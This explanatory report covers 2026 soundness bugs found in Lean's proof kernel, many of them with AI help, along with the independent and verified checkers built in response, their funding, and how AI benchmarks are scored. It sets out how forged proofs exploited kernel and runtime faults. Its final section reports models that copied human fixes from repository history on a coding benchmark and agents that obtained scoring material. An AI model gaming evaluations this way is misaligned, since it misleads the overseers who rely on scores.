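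The fault concerned *nested inductive types*, which are data types that contain themselves inside another type, such as a folder that holds a list of folders. To check such a type, the kernel builds a helper type without the nesting and checks that instead. Some types take a parameter that none of their data uses. The helper type omitted such a parameter, so the kernel never checked what the author had supplied for it. The forged proof supplied an invalid expression that reads a field from a value as if the value belonged to a different type. Lean's ordinary front end would have rejected the expression, but an attacker can write a program that sends definitions straight to the kernel. De Moura calls the fault a programming mistake, not a hole in Lean's logic.

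Nanoda did inspect the hidden expression, but because of an unrelated fault it did not check which type the expression named, so it accepted the forged proof. Jeremy Chen had already reported that fault, and it was gone from nanoda's current version by the time Gopinathan reported the one in Lean. The forged proof had passed a week-old copy. Kumar believed the timing was a coincidence but could not rule out that the AI model had seen Chen's report. Breitner suggested that models had simply become good enough to find such faults.

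The bug also exposed people who had followed Lean's own advice. According to the release notes for the repaired version, an attacker could exploit it even against comparator. Six days earlier, Lean had repaired a kernel fault that Patrick Hulin found with the help of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. According to the notes for that repair, the fault didn't affect comparator, and an attacker in a position to use it already had cruder methods.

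The security researcher Jonathan Brossard then proved 0 = 1 on Lean's strictest settings and sent an advisory to a public security mailing list. *Lean 4 kernel soundness bug* (Brossard, 2026) explains how such a fault could affect official certificates. Common Criteria, the international standard governments use to certify security products, requires mathematical proof at its highest level. If a certificate relied on Lean proofs, somebody would have to recheck them all with a repaired kernel.

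Brossard also noticed that Lean had no published security policy and no private channel for reporting vulnerabilities on GitHub. According to the advisory, dated 2 August, no stable release contained the repair, but Lean dates the release containing it to 28 July. An agreed contact would probably have prevented the confusion, and would have cost almost nothing. The fault later received an entry in the public register of vulnerabilities, with a severity of 6.8 out of 10. Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-72844* reproduces the entry.

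### OpenAI joins the search

De Moura commented on the Collatz case, "This is going to keep happening." Daniel Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, then used an AI system specialised in cybersecurity to look for bugs in Lean's kernel, and its findings led to fixes for six bugs by 1 August. The Lean project classes three of the six as soundness problems, one as a possible soundness problem and two as having no known harmful effect. Only one of the six affected people who used comparator. De Moura reports that nanoda caught all six.

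OpenAI's internal models then found three more ways to prove `False`, which Lean's release notes for version 4.34.0 describe. One involved the kernel's record of past comparisons. If the kernel had found that A equals B and that B equals C, it concluded that A equals C without testing that pair. This is sound in ordinary mathematics, but the kernel's equality test sometimes fails to recognise that two things are equal, so its result could depend on the order of the comparisons. An OpenAI agent built two different attacks on this weakness, and nanoda rejected both.

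The second route got past both Lean's kernel and nanoda, an independent checker. Lean treats any two proofs of the same proposition as equal, so it must never allow data to be extracted from a proof. If one proof could contain a 0 and another a 1, then 0 would equal 1. The kernel guards against this by checking whether something is a proposition, but when it couldn't work out the answer, it treated the answer as no instead of rejecting the input. Lean's developers believe that lean4lean, another independent checker, does not have this fault. According to Lean's notes for version 4.33.1, their first repair missed an old copy of the faulty test elsewhere in the kernel, so they had to make a second repair.

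The third route went through the runtime, the supporting code that manages memory while Lean runs. To determine when to free an object's memory, the runtime counts how many places use that object. On a machine with at least 18 gigabytes of free memory, an attacker could push that counter past its limit, make the runtime free an object still in use, and exploit the resulting memory corruption to build a proof of `False`. Nanoda has its own runtime, so this attack did not affect it.

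De Moura published a second postmortem, covering the whole bug hunt, on 24 August.

### Faults outside the kernel

A kernel is a program, so it can give wrong answers even when its rules are perfect. Lean's runtime had already failed one test in April. Ten AI agents had written lean-zip, a program for compressing files, and proved in Lean that decompressing a compressed file of less than a gigabyte gives back the original. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (kirancodes.me) describes how Gopinathan tried to break lean-zip with a Claude agent. Gopinathan first removed the theorems and documentation, in case the agent gave up when it learned that the code was verified.

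The agent ran 16 fuzzers for about 19 hours and fed the program more than 105 million inputs. It found no memory faults in the verified code. It did find one in Lean's runtime, which affected every version of Lean 4. To store *n* bytes, the runtime reserved *n* + 24 bytes, in arithmetic that wraps round to zero at 2⁶⁴. When a malicious file asked for 2⁶⁴ − 1 bytes, the sum came to 23:

```
(2⁶⁴ − 1) + 24 = 2⁶⁴ + 23, which wraps round to 23
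```

The runtime then let the program read far more than 23 bytes into that space. The agent also crashed the part of lean-zip that reads archive headers, which nobody had verified. The theorems covered neither fault, which is good evidence that verification works but also a reason to worry about the unverified code beneath verified programs.

The security firm Trail of Bits found another runtime fault while testing a code-review method with GPT-5.6. The firm's *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) explains that Lean's definition of extracting part of a text gives an empty result if the starting position is extremely large, but the compiled code returned the whole text. Combining the two results produced a contradiction, which allowed a very short "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem. This fault was less dangerous than the kernel faults because an auditor would have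 seen that the proof relied on an extra axiom for compiled code. Contributors fixed the memory problem about three hours after the report, and the mismatch between the definition and the code within five days.

Some of the weak points are in other projects' code. Lean uses GMP, a separate open-source library, for arithmetic on very large numbers, and older versions of GMP have bugs that can make Lean's results wrong in rare cases. Lean's official Linux releases used one of those versions until August because the build system had inherited it. Replacing an old library is routine maintenance that is easy to put off until someone looks for bugs.

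### How much a second checker adds

Suppose Lean's kernel wrongly accepts a given forged proof with probability *p*, and an independent checker does so with probability *q*. If the two fail independently, both accept it with probability *pq*. If *p* and *q* are both 1%, the probability that both accept it is one in 10,000.

Now suppose there is also a shared cause, such as a piece of code that one checker copied from the other, which fools both with probability *c*. Then

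```
chance that both accept = c + (1 − c) × p × q
```

| Each checker's own chance of failing | Shared cause | Chance that both fail |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | 0.01% |
| 1% | 0.5% | 0.51% |
| 0.1% | 0.5% | 0.50% |
| 1% | 0.05% | 0.06% |

A 0.5% chance of a shared cause making both checkers fail raises the combined risk to about 50 times what it would be if their failures were independent. Cutting that chance to a tenth removes nearly nine-tenths of the risk, while making both checkers ten times more reliable in other respects hardly reduces it. Adding a third checker doesn't protect against the shared cause if it copied the same code.

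Mario Carneiro is building lean4lean, a separate checker written in a different language from Lean's official kernel, together with a proof that it follows Lean's logic. But it handles inductive types with a translation of the official kernel's method, so it had the Collatz fault too. Using it to double-check the forged proof would have given the same wrong answer.

Separately written code isn't always enough either, because checkers read the same exported file and some accept facts recorded in it without recomputing them. Lean's *Checker "kiota"*, an entry in a public testing ground for kernels, describes a newer checker that recomputes two such facts. Its author says it is not a modified copy of nanoda.

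The Collatz case exposed another weakness in the formula, which treats a forged proof as if it had been picked at random. An attacker designs the proof, and in July one proof exploited unrelated faults in Lean and nanoda. Against an attacker, *p* and *q* are better understood as the chance that each checker contains any usable fault. If each chance is 30%, both checkers contain one 9% of the time, and an attacker can sometimes combine the two faults in a single proof.

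The OpenAI findings allow a rough estimate of how often nanoda fails when Lean does. Of the six confirmed soundness problems, nanoda caught five and missed one. If the official kernel accepts a forged proof 1% of the time and nanoda also accepts it in one of six such cases, both fail 0.17% of the time. That is 17 times the rate for two independent checkers that each fail 1% of the time. But with only six cases, the true share that nanoda misses could be from under 1% to about 64%, and OpenAI's models did not sample faults at random.

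### Paulson's objection

Lawrence Paulson, who started Isabelle, doubts that independent checkers are worthwhile. To allow independent checking, Lean stores a complete record of every proof, which takes a lot of memory. Paulson (2026) wrote in *Why is it all in the kernel?* on 30 July that he knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught an error that a kernel had missed. He compared the practice to towing a spare car everywhere, only to find after a breakdown that the spare does not work either.

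De Moura's postmortem appeared two days later and reported that nanoda had caught all of Selsam's first findings. This partly answers the objection, because nanoda would have stopped those attacks, which is most of what a user wants from a second checker. But OpenAI's models found the faults, and nanoda then rejected attacks that were already known. It did not expose an error in a result that somebody believed. Nanoda's record of five out of six is much better than that of Paulson's spare car, but the proof that fooled both checkers in August also supports Paulson.

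Paulson's other argument, about design, fits the year's evidence better. Lean and Rocq build inductive types and similar features into their kernels. Isabelle and HOL Light construct them outside the kernel from a few basic principles, so a mistake in the construction can't produce a false theorem. Paulson admits that this work is tedious, but people only have to do it once. The Collatz fault was in the part of Lean's kernel that handles these features, and several of the August repairs concerned that part too. Paulson adds that a number of Rocq's soundness bugs came from pattern matching with recursive functions, which is also built into the kernel.

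Isabelle has had soundness bugs too, as Paulson says, and a fair comparison would need an equally determined AI search for bugs in HOL Light. Lean also can't adopt a small kernel without extensive rebuilding. Still, its developers seem to accept part of the criticism. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) reports that Arthur Adjedj is renovating the official kernel and working on simpler ones.

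### Who found the faults and who paid

| Fault in Lean or its checkers | Found by | Repaired by | Known payers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disguised negative number | Hanson | GasStationManager | None named |
| Memory request that wraps round | Gopinathan, with Claude | Repair pending in April | None named |
| Kernel fault of 22 July | Hulin, with GPT-5.6 Sol | Lean's developers | None named |
| Collatz fault | Kumar and Gopinathan | De Moura, with Breitner reviewing | Amazon and Lean FRO, for the repair |
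| Nanoda's unchecked type name | Chen | Not stated | None named |
| Selsam's findings | Selsam, with OpenAI's models | Lean's developers | OpenAI, for the search |
| Text-cutting fault | Trail of Bits, with GPT-5.6 | Contributors hargoniX and Rob23oba | Trail of Bits, for the search |

OpenAI was not on Lean's list of sponsors, but its help was valuable in-kind support. Helping also served OpenAI's interests, because the company publishes mathematics with Lean code attached, and that code is worth less if people doubt the checker. Searching for soundness bugs can also be graded automatically, and under the multitask model, labs would supply that kind of work first.

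People paid by Amazon and by Lean FRO's donors did most of the repairs. The Collatz repair took an hour, but Lean's August release listed twelve changes to the kernel, and the overhaul was still under way in October. Breitner has to review Adjedj's changes and make matching ones to con-leche, a checker with a machine-checked proof of consistency.

The funding for nanoda is the least clear. In January Böving said comparator would eventually support it. After the Collatz case, Lean FRO made nanoda the default on its public comparator website and began tracking its updates daily, and every copy of Lean has included it since October. Nanoda is now far more important than it was, but de Moura, who credits Bailey with writing it, does not name anyone who pays for its upkeep. Lean FRO said in August that it was supporting experts who develop new kernels or look for bugs, which may include Bailey.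 Whoever maintains nanoda presumably has to follow each change Adjedj makes to the official kernel, and a user whose copy is a week out of date may be exposed, as in July.

Lean 4.35.0 has a command that rechecks a project with the official kernel and four others. The command also runs a version of the official kernel that stops when its memory is corrupted, so the corruption can't cause a wrong answer. De Moura warns that the current way of feeding proofs to outside checkers does not scale to the largest AI-written projects, one of which exceeds 50 million lines. Scaling it will require a more compact file format and a way to recheck only what has changed, and Lean FRO is working on both.

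### How many faults remain

Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching and marking some, then counting how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. The same method could estimate the number of bugs in a proof checker. If two separate searches each found ten bugs and five were the same, there would be about twenty in all (10 × 10 ÷ 5). If the searches had no bugs in common, the total could be far larger. But Lean's developers repaired each bug as soon as they could, so a later search could not find it again.

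The 2026 searches don't show how many bugs remain. Stérin's search in March found none in Lean's official kernel, even though the Collatz fault was already there. Finding fewer bugs over time would be encouraging only if the searchers were trying as hard as before with models at least as good.

It is also unclear whether more money would have prevented the faults. The best evidence that it would is de Moura's remark that finishing lean4lean's correctness proof for inductive types would have exposed the Collatz fault. More paid time might have completed that proof sooner. But Lean FRO had about 20 staff and several million dollars a year, and the fault was in every version of Lean 4 until July. General funding had not led to a determined attack on the kernel. AI models made such an attack much faster in 2026, when a year earlier it would have required long work by scarce experts. A proper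 test would compare similar checkers with different budgets after equally thorough searches, but Lean and Rocq differ in design, in age and in the hints that Stérin's model received.

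## Who pays to prove that a proof checker is correct

A mathematical proof that a checker is correct can rule out whole classes of bug, including ones nobody has thought to look for. Searching for bugs can't show that none are left. Until 2026, Lean had only parts of a correctness proof. It now has two checkers that each come with one, and an AI model wrote both proofs.

### What such a proof has to show

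Lean gives every expression a type. The number 3 has the type of natural numbers, and the type of a proof is the proposition that it proves. To show that Lean's rules can't lead to a contradiction, logicians translate them into set theory. Each type *t* becomes a set, written [*t*], and each expression *e* becomes an object, [*e*]. They then show that every rule of the logic respects two conditions:

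```
if e has type t,                   then [e] is a member of [t]
if Lean treats e and e′ as equal,  then [e] = [e′]
```

The rule for applying a function is an easy case. If *f* turns inputs of type A into outputs of type B, and *a* has type A, then *f*(*a*) has type B. In the translation, *f* becomes an ordinary function from the set [A] to the set [B], so applying it to a member of [A] gives a member of [B]. `False` becomes the empty set. A proof of `False` would have to be a member of the empty set, so there can't be one.

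A translation that works for all the rules is called a *model*. Mario Carneiro worked one out for Lean 3 in his 2019 thesis at Carnegie Mellon University. The model needs very large sets, because Lean sorts its types into an endless series of levels, and each level has to contain everything built from the levels below. Carneiro therefore added *inaccessible cardinals* to standard set theory. These are infinite sizes that the usual operations on smaller sets can never reach. He assumed that, for every whole number *n*, at least *n* inaccessible cardinals exist.

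A consistent logic doesn't guarantee a correct checker. The Collatz bug was a programming mistake, and Lean's logic was fine. A kernel has one procedure that works out the type of an expression and another that decides whether two expressions are equal. The correctness proof must show that whenever these procedures give an answer, that answer is correct under the logic. It doesn't have to show that the checker accepts every valid proof, so even a checker that rejected every proof would be sound.

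The program that runs must also follow the algorithm. A proof written in Lean is about Lean's definitions, but a compiler turns those definitions into machine code, and the two can differ. One example is the text-cutting fault that Trail of Bits reported in September, which affected every stable version of Lean up to 4.33.1. A checker that relied on the faulty function could have behaved differently from its algorithm even if the algorithm's correctness proof was flawless.

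### Why the proof has to assume something

Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, from 1931, says that a consistent theory that includes basic arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency. Suppose somebody proved in Lean, with no further assumptions, that a checker able to handle all of Lean's valid proofs never accepts a proof of `False`. Lean would then have proved its own consistency, which only an inconsistent theory can do. The best available result has a condition attached:

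```
If this set theory is consistent,
then nothing the checker accepts contains a proof of False.
```

Lean cannot prove the first line, so users have to trust it. That seems a small thing to assume, since mathematicians have used standard set theory for about a century, and inaccessible cardinals for most of that time, without finding a contradiction. By contrast, people found a series of programming mistakes in Lean's official kernel from July to August 2026.

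There is also a practical circularity, because a proof assistant has to check the correctness proof. If that proof assistant has a soundness bug, the proof could be worthless, but only if its author exploited the bug, by accident or on purpose. This possibility is worth taking seriously when the author is an AI model, although Joachim Breitner of Lean FRO has never seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean unless somebody had asked it to. Rechecking the proof with other kernels reduces the risk.

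### Earlier work on other proof assistants

In 2006 John Harrison, then at Intel, used HOL Light to prove that its own logic is consistent. Because of Gödel's theorem, HOL Light could not prove this for its full logic without an extra axiom, so Harrison produced two proofs. The first showed, in ordinary HOL Light, that the logic is consistent without the axiom that an infinite set exists. The second showed that the full logic is consistent, using a version of HOL Light with an added axiom about larger sets. Both proofs covered a simplified version of the kernel that could not introduce new definitions, and neither covered the compiled program.

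CakeML is a programming language whose compiler has a machine-checked proof that the machine code it produces behaves as the source code specifies. Magnus Myreen, Scott Owens and colleagues published the first full version in 2014. In 2022 Myreen's group at Chalmers University in Sweden released Candle, a version of HOL Light that runs on CakeML and has a correctness proof extending from the logic to the machine code. Users no longer have to trust a compiler, but they still have to trust the processor, the operating system and the separate proof assistant that checked the proof.

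Rocq has a much richer logic than HOL Light, which makes its checker harder to prove correct. MetaRocq, a project led by Matthieu Sozeau at Inria, published a verified checker for a large part of that logic in 2020. Its developers derive consistency from the assumption that every calculation in the logic eventually finishes, rather than from a model in set theory. They also assume that Rocq's test for acceptable recursive functions is right. That second assumption leaves a real gap, since Paulson traces several of Rocq's soundness bugs to pattern matching with recursive functions.

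### How Lean outgrew its proof

In *Lean4Lean*, Carneiro recalls that nobody reported a soundness bug in Lean 3's kernel in its entire release history. Lean 4 then extended the kernel, mostly for speed. It added fast arithmetic on large numbers, nested inductive types, a direct way to read a field from a record, and a rule that a record equals the one you get by taking it apart and putting its fields back together. Nested inductive types and the record rule changed the logic enough that the 2019 proof in Carneiro's thesis no longer applied directly. The independent checkers written for Lean 3 also stopped working, and Carneiro calls this "a cautionary tale".

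Lean4Lean was meant to repair both losses. By the time the first version of the paper, *Lean4Lean*, appeared in March 2024, the work had exposed a soundness bug in the official kernel, which developers fixed. The checker could handle all of Mathlib but ran 20% to 50% slower than the official kernel. Proving the checker correct was the much larger job. A later version of the paper describes inductive types as a known gap and the biggest piece of theory still to do.

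The Collatz bug turned up in that gap in July 2026. Users had known for more than two years that nobody had proved this part of the kernel correct. Carneiro, the only person working on a proof, had not finished it. AI may since have finished before him. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) reports a rumour that AI has completed lean4lean's metatheory, but nobody has published the result.

### The checker Breitner abandoned

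Breitner took a kind of early parental leave from July 2026, as his first child was due in September. He planned to go paragliding and cycling, and did some of that, but admits he is "really bad at not working". Without an assignment, he felt free to try more experimental ideas.

Breitner assumed at first that a verified checker would have to wait until Carneiro finished the theory, so he tried a *verifying* checker, which justifies every step it takes but has no general proof of correctness. On 30 July, two days after the Collatz report, he asked Claude to turn a copy of nanoda into one. Each time the program simplified *e* to *e′*, it also had to prove [*e*] = [*e′*] in a small built-in version of set theory. Each time it decided that *e* had type *t*, it had to prove that [*e*] was a member of [*t*]. The built-in system would reject a faulty step, so a bug in the rest of the program would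 be harmless.

After a few weeks the program could check a sizeable part of Mathlib, but it was too slow to be practical. It had to build and carry around very long statements about sets, and it had to repeat work. For example, before it could justify simplifying "the function that adds 1, applied to 3" to "3 + 1", it had to check that 3 is an input the function accepts. It needed this separate check even if it had already shown that the whole expression stood for a member of some set. The rules of an ordinary type system make the check unnecessary, since an application only has a type if the function and its input match. Breitner gave up on the idea and put the code online as an archive.

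Breitner kept one part of the abandoned checker. To justify nested inductive types, he had written a procedure that builds them from simpler types and proves that the result obeys the right rules. He extended it to every kind of inductive type in Lean. The finished tool constructs them all from equality, quotients, pairs, the natural numbers and a type with a single element. He announced it on 17 August as lean-inductive-models and later called it the reason the abandoned checker was a crucial step towards the next one. The method is close to the one Paulson recommends.

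### Con-leche and con-ron

The next checker was con-leche, which de Moura announced on 15 October as part of Lean. Claude's Fable and Opus models wrote both the program and its correctness proof under what de Moura calls heavy supervision by Breitner. The theorem covers both the logic and the algorithm. It states that every collection of definitions and proofs that con-leche accepts has a model in set theory, which follows Carneiro's model.

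The verified checker con-leche runs quickly, despite verified software's reputation for being slow. It executes 31% fewer instructions than the official kernel when checking Mathlib, and takes about 100 seconds with eight threads (parts of a program that run at the same time). People are more likely to use a verified checker routinely if it takes no longer than an unverified one.

Con-leche is written in Lean, so it depends on Lean's compiler and runtime, including the code for arithmetic on large numbers. The bug hunts had found faults in that layer. Breitner used AI to translate the program into Rust, calling the new version con-ron. He then used Aeneas, a tool for proving things about Rust code in Lean, to show that con-ron follows con-leche's algorithm. Con-ron still depends on Rust's compiler and on Aeneas interpreting the Rust code correctly. But to get past both checkers, a forged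 proof would now have to exploit a fault in Lean's compiler or runtime and another in Rust's that has the same effect.

In the formula for two checkers, this greatly reduces the part of the shared cause *c* that comes from compilers. It doesn't protect against a mistake in the theorem itself. If the statement of con-leche's correctness were subtly too weak, con-ron would inherit the weakness. As with any other specification, somebody has to read the statement and judge whether it is strong enough.

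### A proof of the Riemann hypothesis

Con-leche had a demanding test five weeks later. On 20 November the number theorist Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how the prime numbers are distributed. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean and came without a paper. Alpöge works for Anthropic and found the proof while working with Claude, as Maier (2026) notes in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines*.

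Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), published a log of the checks on the day of the release. The exported proof was 62 gigabytes. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) records that con-leche accepted it in 3 minutes 15 seconds on 64 threads. Nanoda needed almost 28 minutes on 80 threads, so con-leche used roughly a tenth of the computing. Lean's official kernel, which uses a single thread, was still checking the export when Sutherland last updated the page that evening.

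The copies of con-leche and con-ron that came with Lean 4.36.0 had declined to check the proof because it uses a *reflexive* inductive type, which they did not support. In such a type, an object can contain a function that returns more objects of the same type, as in a tree whose nodes each have infinitely many branches. Sutherland had to build a newer version of con-leche from its source code. Declining is the safe response, and it didn't matter much here because Breitner and many other experts were paying attention. An ordinary company that wanted to check its own software that week would have had to wait for the next release or work out how to build the newer version itself.

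The next day the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof. It applied four tests that Xena had published nine days earlier, on the statement, the compilation, the match between the two and the validity of the proof. By then con-ron had also accepted the proof. The verification statement uses con-leche and con-ron to address the worry that a proof might exploit a flaw in Lean's logic. More unverified kernels can't address that worry, because they would all implement the same flawed logic.

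The verified checkers made the verdict more credible but did not change it, since nanoda and lean4lean accepted the proof too. Anthropic's models wrote both the famous proof and con-leche, one of the programs that checked it. This is less awkward than it may seem, because people can check con-leche's correctness proof without trusting whoever wrote it, and Chris Bailey wrote nanoda well before either existed.

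### Who paid

| Work | Published | How far the proof reaches | Main known payers |
|---|---|---|---|
| HOL Light's self-verification | 2006 | A simplified kernel | Intel, through Harrison's salary |
| Carneiro's thesis | 2019 | Lean 3's logic | Carnegie Mellon, where Carneiro was a student |
| MetaRocq | From 2020 | The algorithm, for much of Rocq's logic | Inria, universities, European Research Council |
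| CakeML and Candle | 2014 and 2022 | Machine code | Research funders in Britain, Australia and Sweden |
| Lean4lean | From 2024 | Parts of the algorithm | Hoskinson Center at Carnegie Mellon |
| Con-leche | 2026 | The whole algorithm | Probably Lean FRO |
| Con-ron | 2026 | Rust source code | Probably Lean FRO |

Almost all the money before 2026 was for research. The European grant that paid for part of MetaRocq went to Nicolas Tabareau at Inria for a broader programme on Rocq's logic. CakeML's funders wanted a verified compiler, which people could later use to build a proof checker, among other things. The cryptocurrency entrepreneur Charles Hoskinson gave Carnegie Mellon $20 million in 2021 to create the Hoskinson Center, which covers formal mathematics in general, so only a small part of that can have gone to lean4lean. Carneiro has since moved to Chalmers and the University of Gothenburg.

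These funders paid for new results, and a checker can make a good paper even if nobody uses it. Most people who use HOL Light or Rocq still rely on the ordinary kernels. Con-leche is different because Lean FRO could include it in the next release of Lean, with a command for every user to run it.

Con-leche's own funding is harder to establish. Breitner is a principal research software engineer at Lean FRO, and de Moura presents con-leche as work done there. On that account, Lean FRO's donors funded it, including Alex Gerko, the Sloan Foundation and Amazon. But Breitner began the work during his leave, and there is no record of whether Lean FRO paid him then. If it didn't, he did the early experiments unpaid.

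It is also unclear who paid for the use of Claude. De Moura credits the models by name in his announcement but does not mention any donated access. Anthropic was not on Lean's list of sponsors the day before the announcement.

The labour can't have cost much in either case. Breitner first made his request to Claude 11 weeks before de Moura's announcement. At an estimated $333,000 a year for each member of Lean FRO's staff, 11 weeks of one person's time costs about $70,000. The true figure may be lower, because he had a new baby for part of that period. Computing would add to the cost, perhaps substantially, because AI models use a great deal of it when they work on long proofs for weeks.

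### Keeping the proof up to date

A correctness proof covers one version of a checker for one version of the logic. Lean's developers are now changing the logic in a project called the Kernel Logic Renovation, which aims to simplify the rules to make checkers easier to write. Arthur Adjedj is making the changes. Breitner reviews each one, makes the same change to con-leche and repairs its proof.

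If a change made Lean's logic unsound, Breitner would be unable to repair the proof, so this upkeep would also alert Lean's developers to the problem before they released the change.

The cost depends on how often the kernel changes. Two days of Breitner's time per change is a guess, but at that rate a month with twelve changes, like August, would need 24 working days, more than one person has. If the renovation ends and the kernel changes only once a month, upkeep would take 24 days a year and cost about $35,000. Two years of upkeep would then cost about as much as Breitner's original 11 weeks. Claude may do most of the repairs, but a person still has to decide whether the repaired theorem means what it used to.

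Lean FRO also maintains the Lean Kernel Arena, a public website that compares independent checkers. It went live in April 2026, three months before the Collatz bug, and by December it listed 36 checkers. Developers submit their own checkers, so Lean FRO gets a lot of testing and pays only to run the site. When somebody finds a bug in one kernel, the developers can add a test for it and see at once which other kernels have the same bug. They did this with the Collatz exploit and with a related case that Adjedj raised.

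The 36 checkers are not all independent, however. Con-ron, for instance, is a translation of con-leche. Many of the others may have no one to update them when the renovation changes the rules. An outdated checker may decline valid new proofs, as the versions of con-leche and con-ron bundled with Lean 4.36.0 did with the proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

### Neglect, or a fall in price

This history can be read as neglect followed by a lucky rescue. The gap in Lean's theory was public, yet none of the eight areas of work in Lean FRO's plan for the year to July 2026, which ranged from proof automation to educational games, included verifying the kernel. The plan mentions the kernel only as something to stress-test. Carneiro's work depended on a university centre. After the bugs appeared, an employee who happened to be on leave provided the solution.

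The plan for the following six months also gives some support to this view. Lean FRO promised to make independent checking routine and to support new kernels, but did not list a verified checker among its deliverables. Con-leche was in Lean about six weeks after that period began. Despite careful planning, Lean FRO had therefore twice failed to foresee its most important result on trust.

Con-leche depended on more than Breitner's free time. He had a doctorate, experience with Isabelle, and a job that had taught him how Lean works. He also had Carneiro's model to follow, Bailey's checker to experiment on, and Aeneas to connect Rust with Lean. Other people's salaries and grants had paid for most of that. After the Collatz bug, de Moura said Lean FRO was offering support to people who worked on theory or verified kernels, so it would probably have paid for con-leche if Breitner had written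 it during working hours.

The other reading is that the work had always been too expensive and AI lowered the cost. For comparison, Ilya Sergey of the National University of Singapore used Claude to prove the correctness of a safety check in Move, a programming language for financial contracts. Lean FRO reports in a talk that the proof required 39,000 lines of metatheory. It took 27 working days, against an estimated five to six months without AI, which is a reduction by a factor of four or five. Claude handled repairs and routine cases well, but Sergey had to supply the new ideas.

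If Breitner's saving was similar, con-leche would have taken him about a year without AI and cost around $330,000. This estimate is weak because Sergey guessed how long the work would have taken by hand, and Breitner used newer models that may have saved him more. Lean4lean suggests a higher figure, since Carneiro had worked on it for over two years, though not necessarily full time. But Lean4lean has a harder goal, because Carneiro wants to verify an algorithm that closely follows the official kernel, whereas Breitner could design con-leche to suit the proof.

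Lean FRO, with about 20 staff, could have afforded even a year of one engineer's time, so cost alone doesn't explain why it hadn't proved its checker correct. Before 2026 people had found few soundness bugs in Lean, and users were asking for faster compilation and better error messages. Assigning an engineer to metatheory for a year would have looked odd then, though it now looks like a good choice. The work was neglected mostly because Lean FRO had other priorities, and with the same priorities it might have spent a larger budget on something else, such as a better code formatter.

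AI has changed what a funder needs to pay for. Writing the proof used to be the main expense, but AI models can now attempt it repeatedly because a kernel can check each finished proof. Past budgets for projects like MetaRocq are therefore a poor guide to what the next verified checker will cost to write. No similar check could have shown Breitner that the verifying checker would be too slow, that its treatment of inductive types was worth saving, or that a Rust translation would remove more risk than another round of testing. Past budgets are thus still a fair guide to the kind of person the work requires, usually somebody with years of training in logic that a university or public institute paid for.

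Lean now depends heavily on one such person, Breitner. He is the only person de Moura names as keeping con-leche's proof up to date with the kernel, and con-ron's proof depends on con-leche's. Carneiro and a few others could probably learn to do this work. Paying one of them to do it one day a week would produce no new theorem to announce, and would cost about $67,000 a year at Lean FRO's rates, nearly as much as the original labour on con-leche.

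## Who funds the software that runs AI evaluations

An AI evaluation cannot come with a correctness proof like con-leche's, because nobody can state in a formal language what it would mean for a model to be unable to break into a company's network. Confidence in a score depends on people who check the tasks, the scoring and the software that connects them, and recheck them when a model or an operating system changes. The British government and a few foundations pay for much of this work, and labs have begun to pay for some of it.

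### From a model to a score

A *benchmark* is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. One of the best known, SWE-bench Verified, consists of 500 problems from real Python programs. People have already solved each problem, and a model has to solve it again. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* explains how the research non-profit scores models on these problems.

The harness first builds a sandbox containing the program as it was before the repair. Epoch cuts off network access and deletes the program's later history, because a model could otherwise find the human repair there and copy it. The Decoder reports that the testing firm Artificial Analysis dropped a related benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, after finding that some models had done this. In another 2026 evaluation, AI agents got hold of material used for scoring, so maintaining a harness now includes securing it against the models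 it tests.

The harness then sends the model a prompt that describes the problem, the available tools and the budget. Epoch's prompt also tells the model not to change the program's tests. Without that instruction, a model might rename a function while tidying the code, and the scorer would reject a repair that works.

The model issues a command, the harness runs it and returns the output, and this repeats until the model finishes. Evaluators call the software that runs this loop and supplies the tools a *scaffold*. The Decoder reports that in Epoch AI's tests, changing only the scaffold moved GPT-5's score by up to 11 percentage points and that of the Chinese model Kimi K2 Thinking by up to 15. Most evaluators also reach a model through a company's servers. Epoch calls bugs and instability on those servers the biggest source of evaluation errors, particularly for new models.

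Limits on time, memory and text end some attempts early. FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems, requires a short program that returns the answer. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*, that program may run for at most 30 seconds, so a correct program that takes longer scores nothing. Anthropic's *Quantifying Infrastructure Noise in Agentic Coding Evals* reports a 6-point gap between the setups with the most and least computing resources on Terminal-Bench 2.0, which tests command-line work.

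Finally, the scorer runs the program's tests, and the model passes a task only if every test passes. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a task whose tests load a function named `get_annotation`. The instructions never mention that name, so a model that solves the problem but gives the function a different name fails. The score is the number of tasks passed divided by the number attempted, and the number attempted varies. Epoch leaves out 16 tasks that don't run reliably on its machines, OpenAI used 477 tasks for GPT-5, and Anthropic has used all 500 for its later models.

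In February 2026 Epoch upgraded its scaffold, sandboxes and limits, and the same models then scored significantly higher. Anyone who had used the old scores to argue that a model was too weak to be dangerous would have underestimated its abilities.

### How a few broken tasks reverse a ranking

Suppose a benchmark has 200 tasks and 10 of them are broken in the same way as the `get_annotation` task. Model A writes working solutions to all 10 but fails them because it doesn't use the expected names. Model B was trained on the original solutions and reproduces the expected names in 8.

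| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Sound tasks passed, of 190 | 120 | 114 |
| Broken tasks passed, of 10 | 0 | 8 |
| Reported score | 60.0% | 61.0% |
| Score on sound tasks only | 63.2% | 60.0% |

Model B wins on the reported score, although A passes more of the sound tasks. More generally, let *b* be the share of broken tasks, *d* A's lead on the sound tasks and *g* B's lead on the broken ones. B comes out ahead if

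```
b × g > (1 − b) × d
```

If 5% of the tasks are broken, the ranking can reverse only when *g* is more than 19 times *d*. Even if B passes every broken task and A passes none, the ranking can reverse only when A's true lead is under about 5.3 points. If both models fail all the broken tasks, their order stays the same and both scores are too low.

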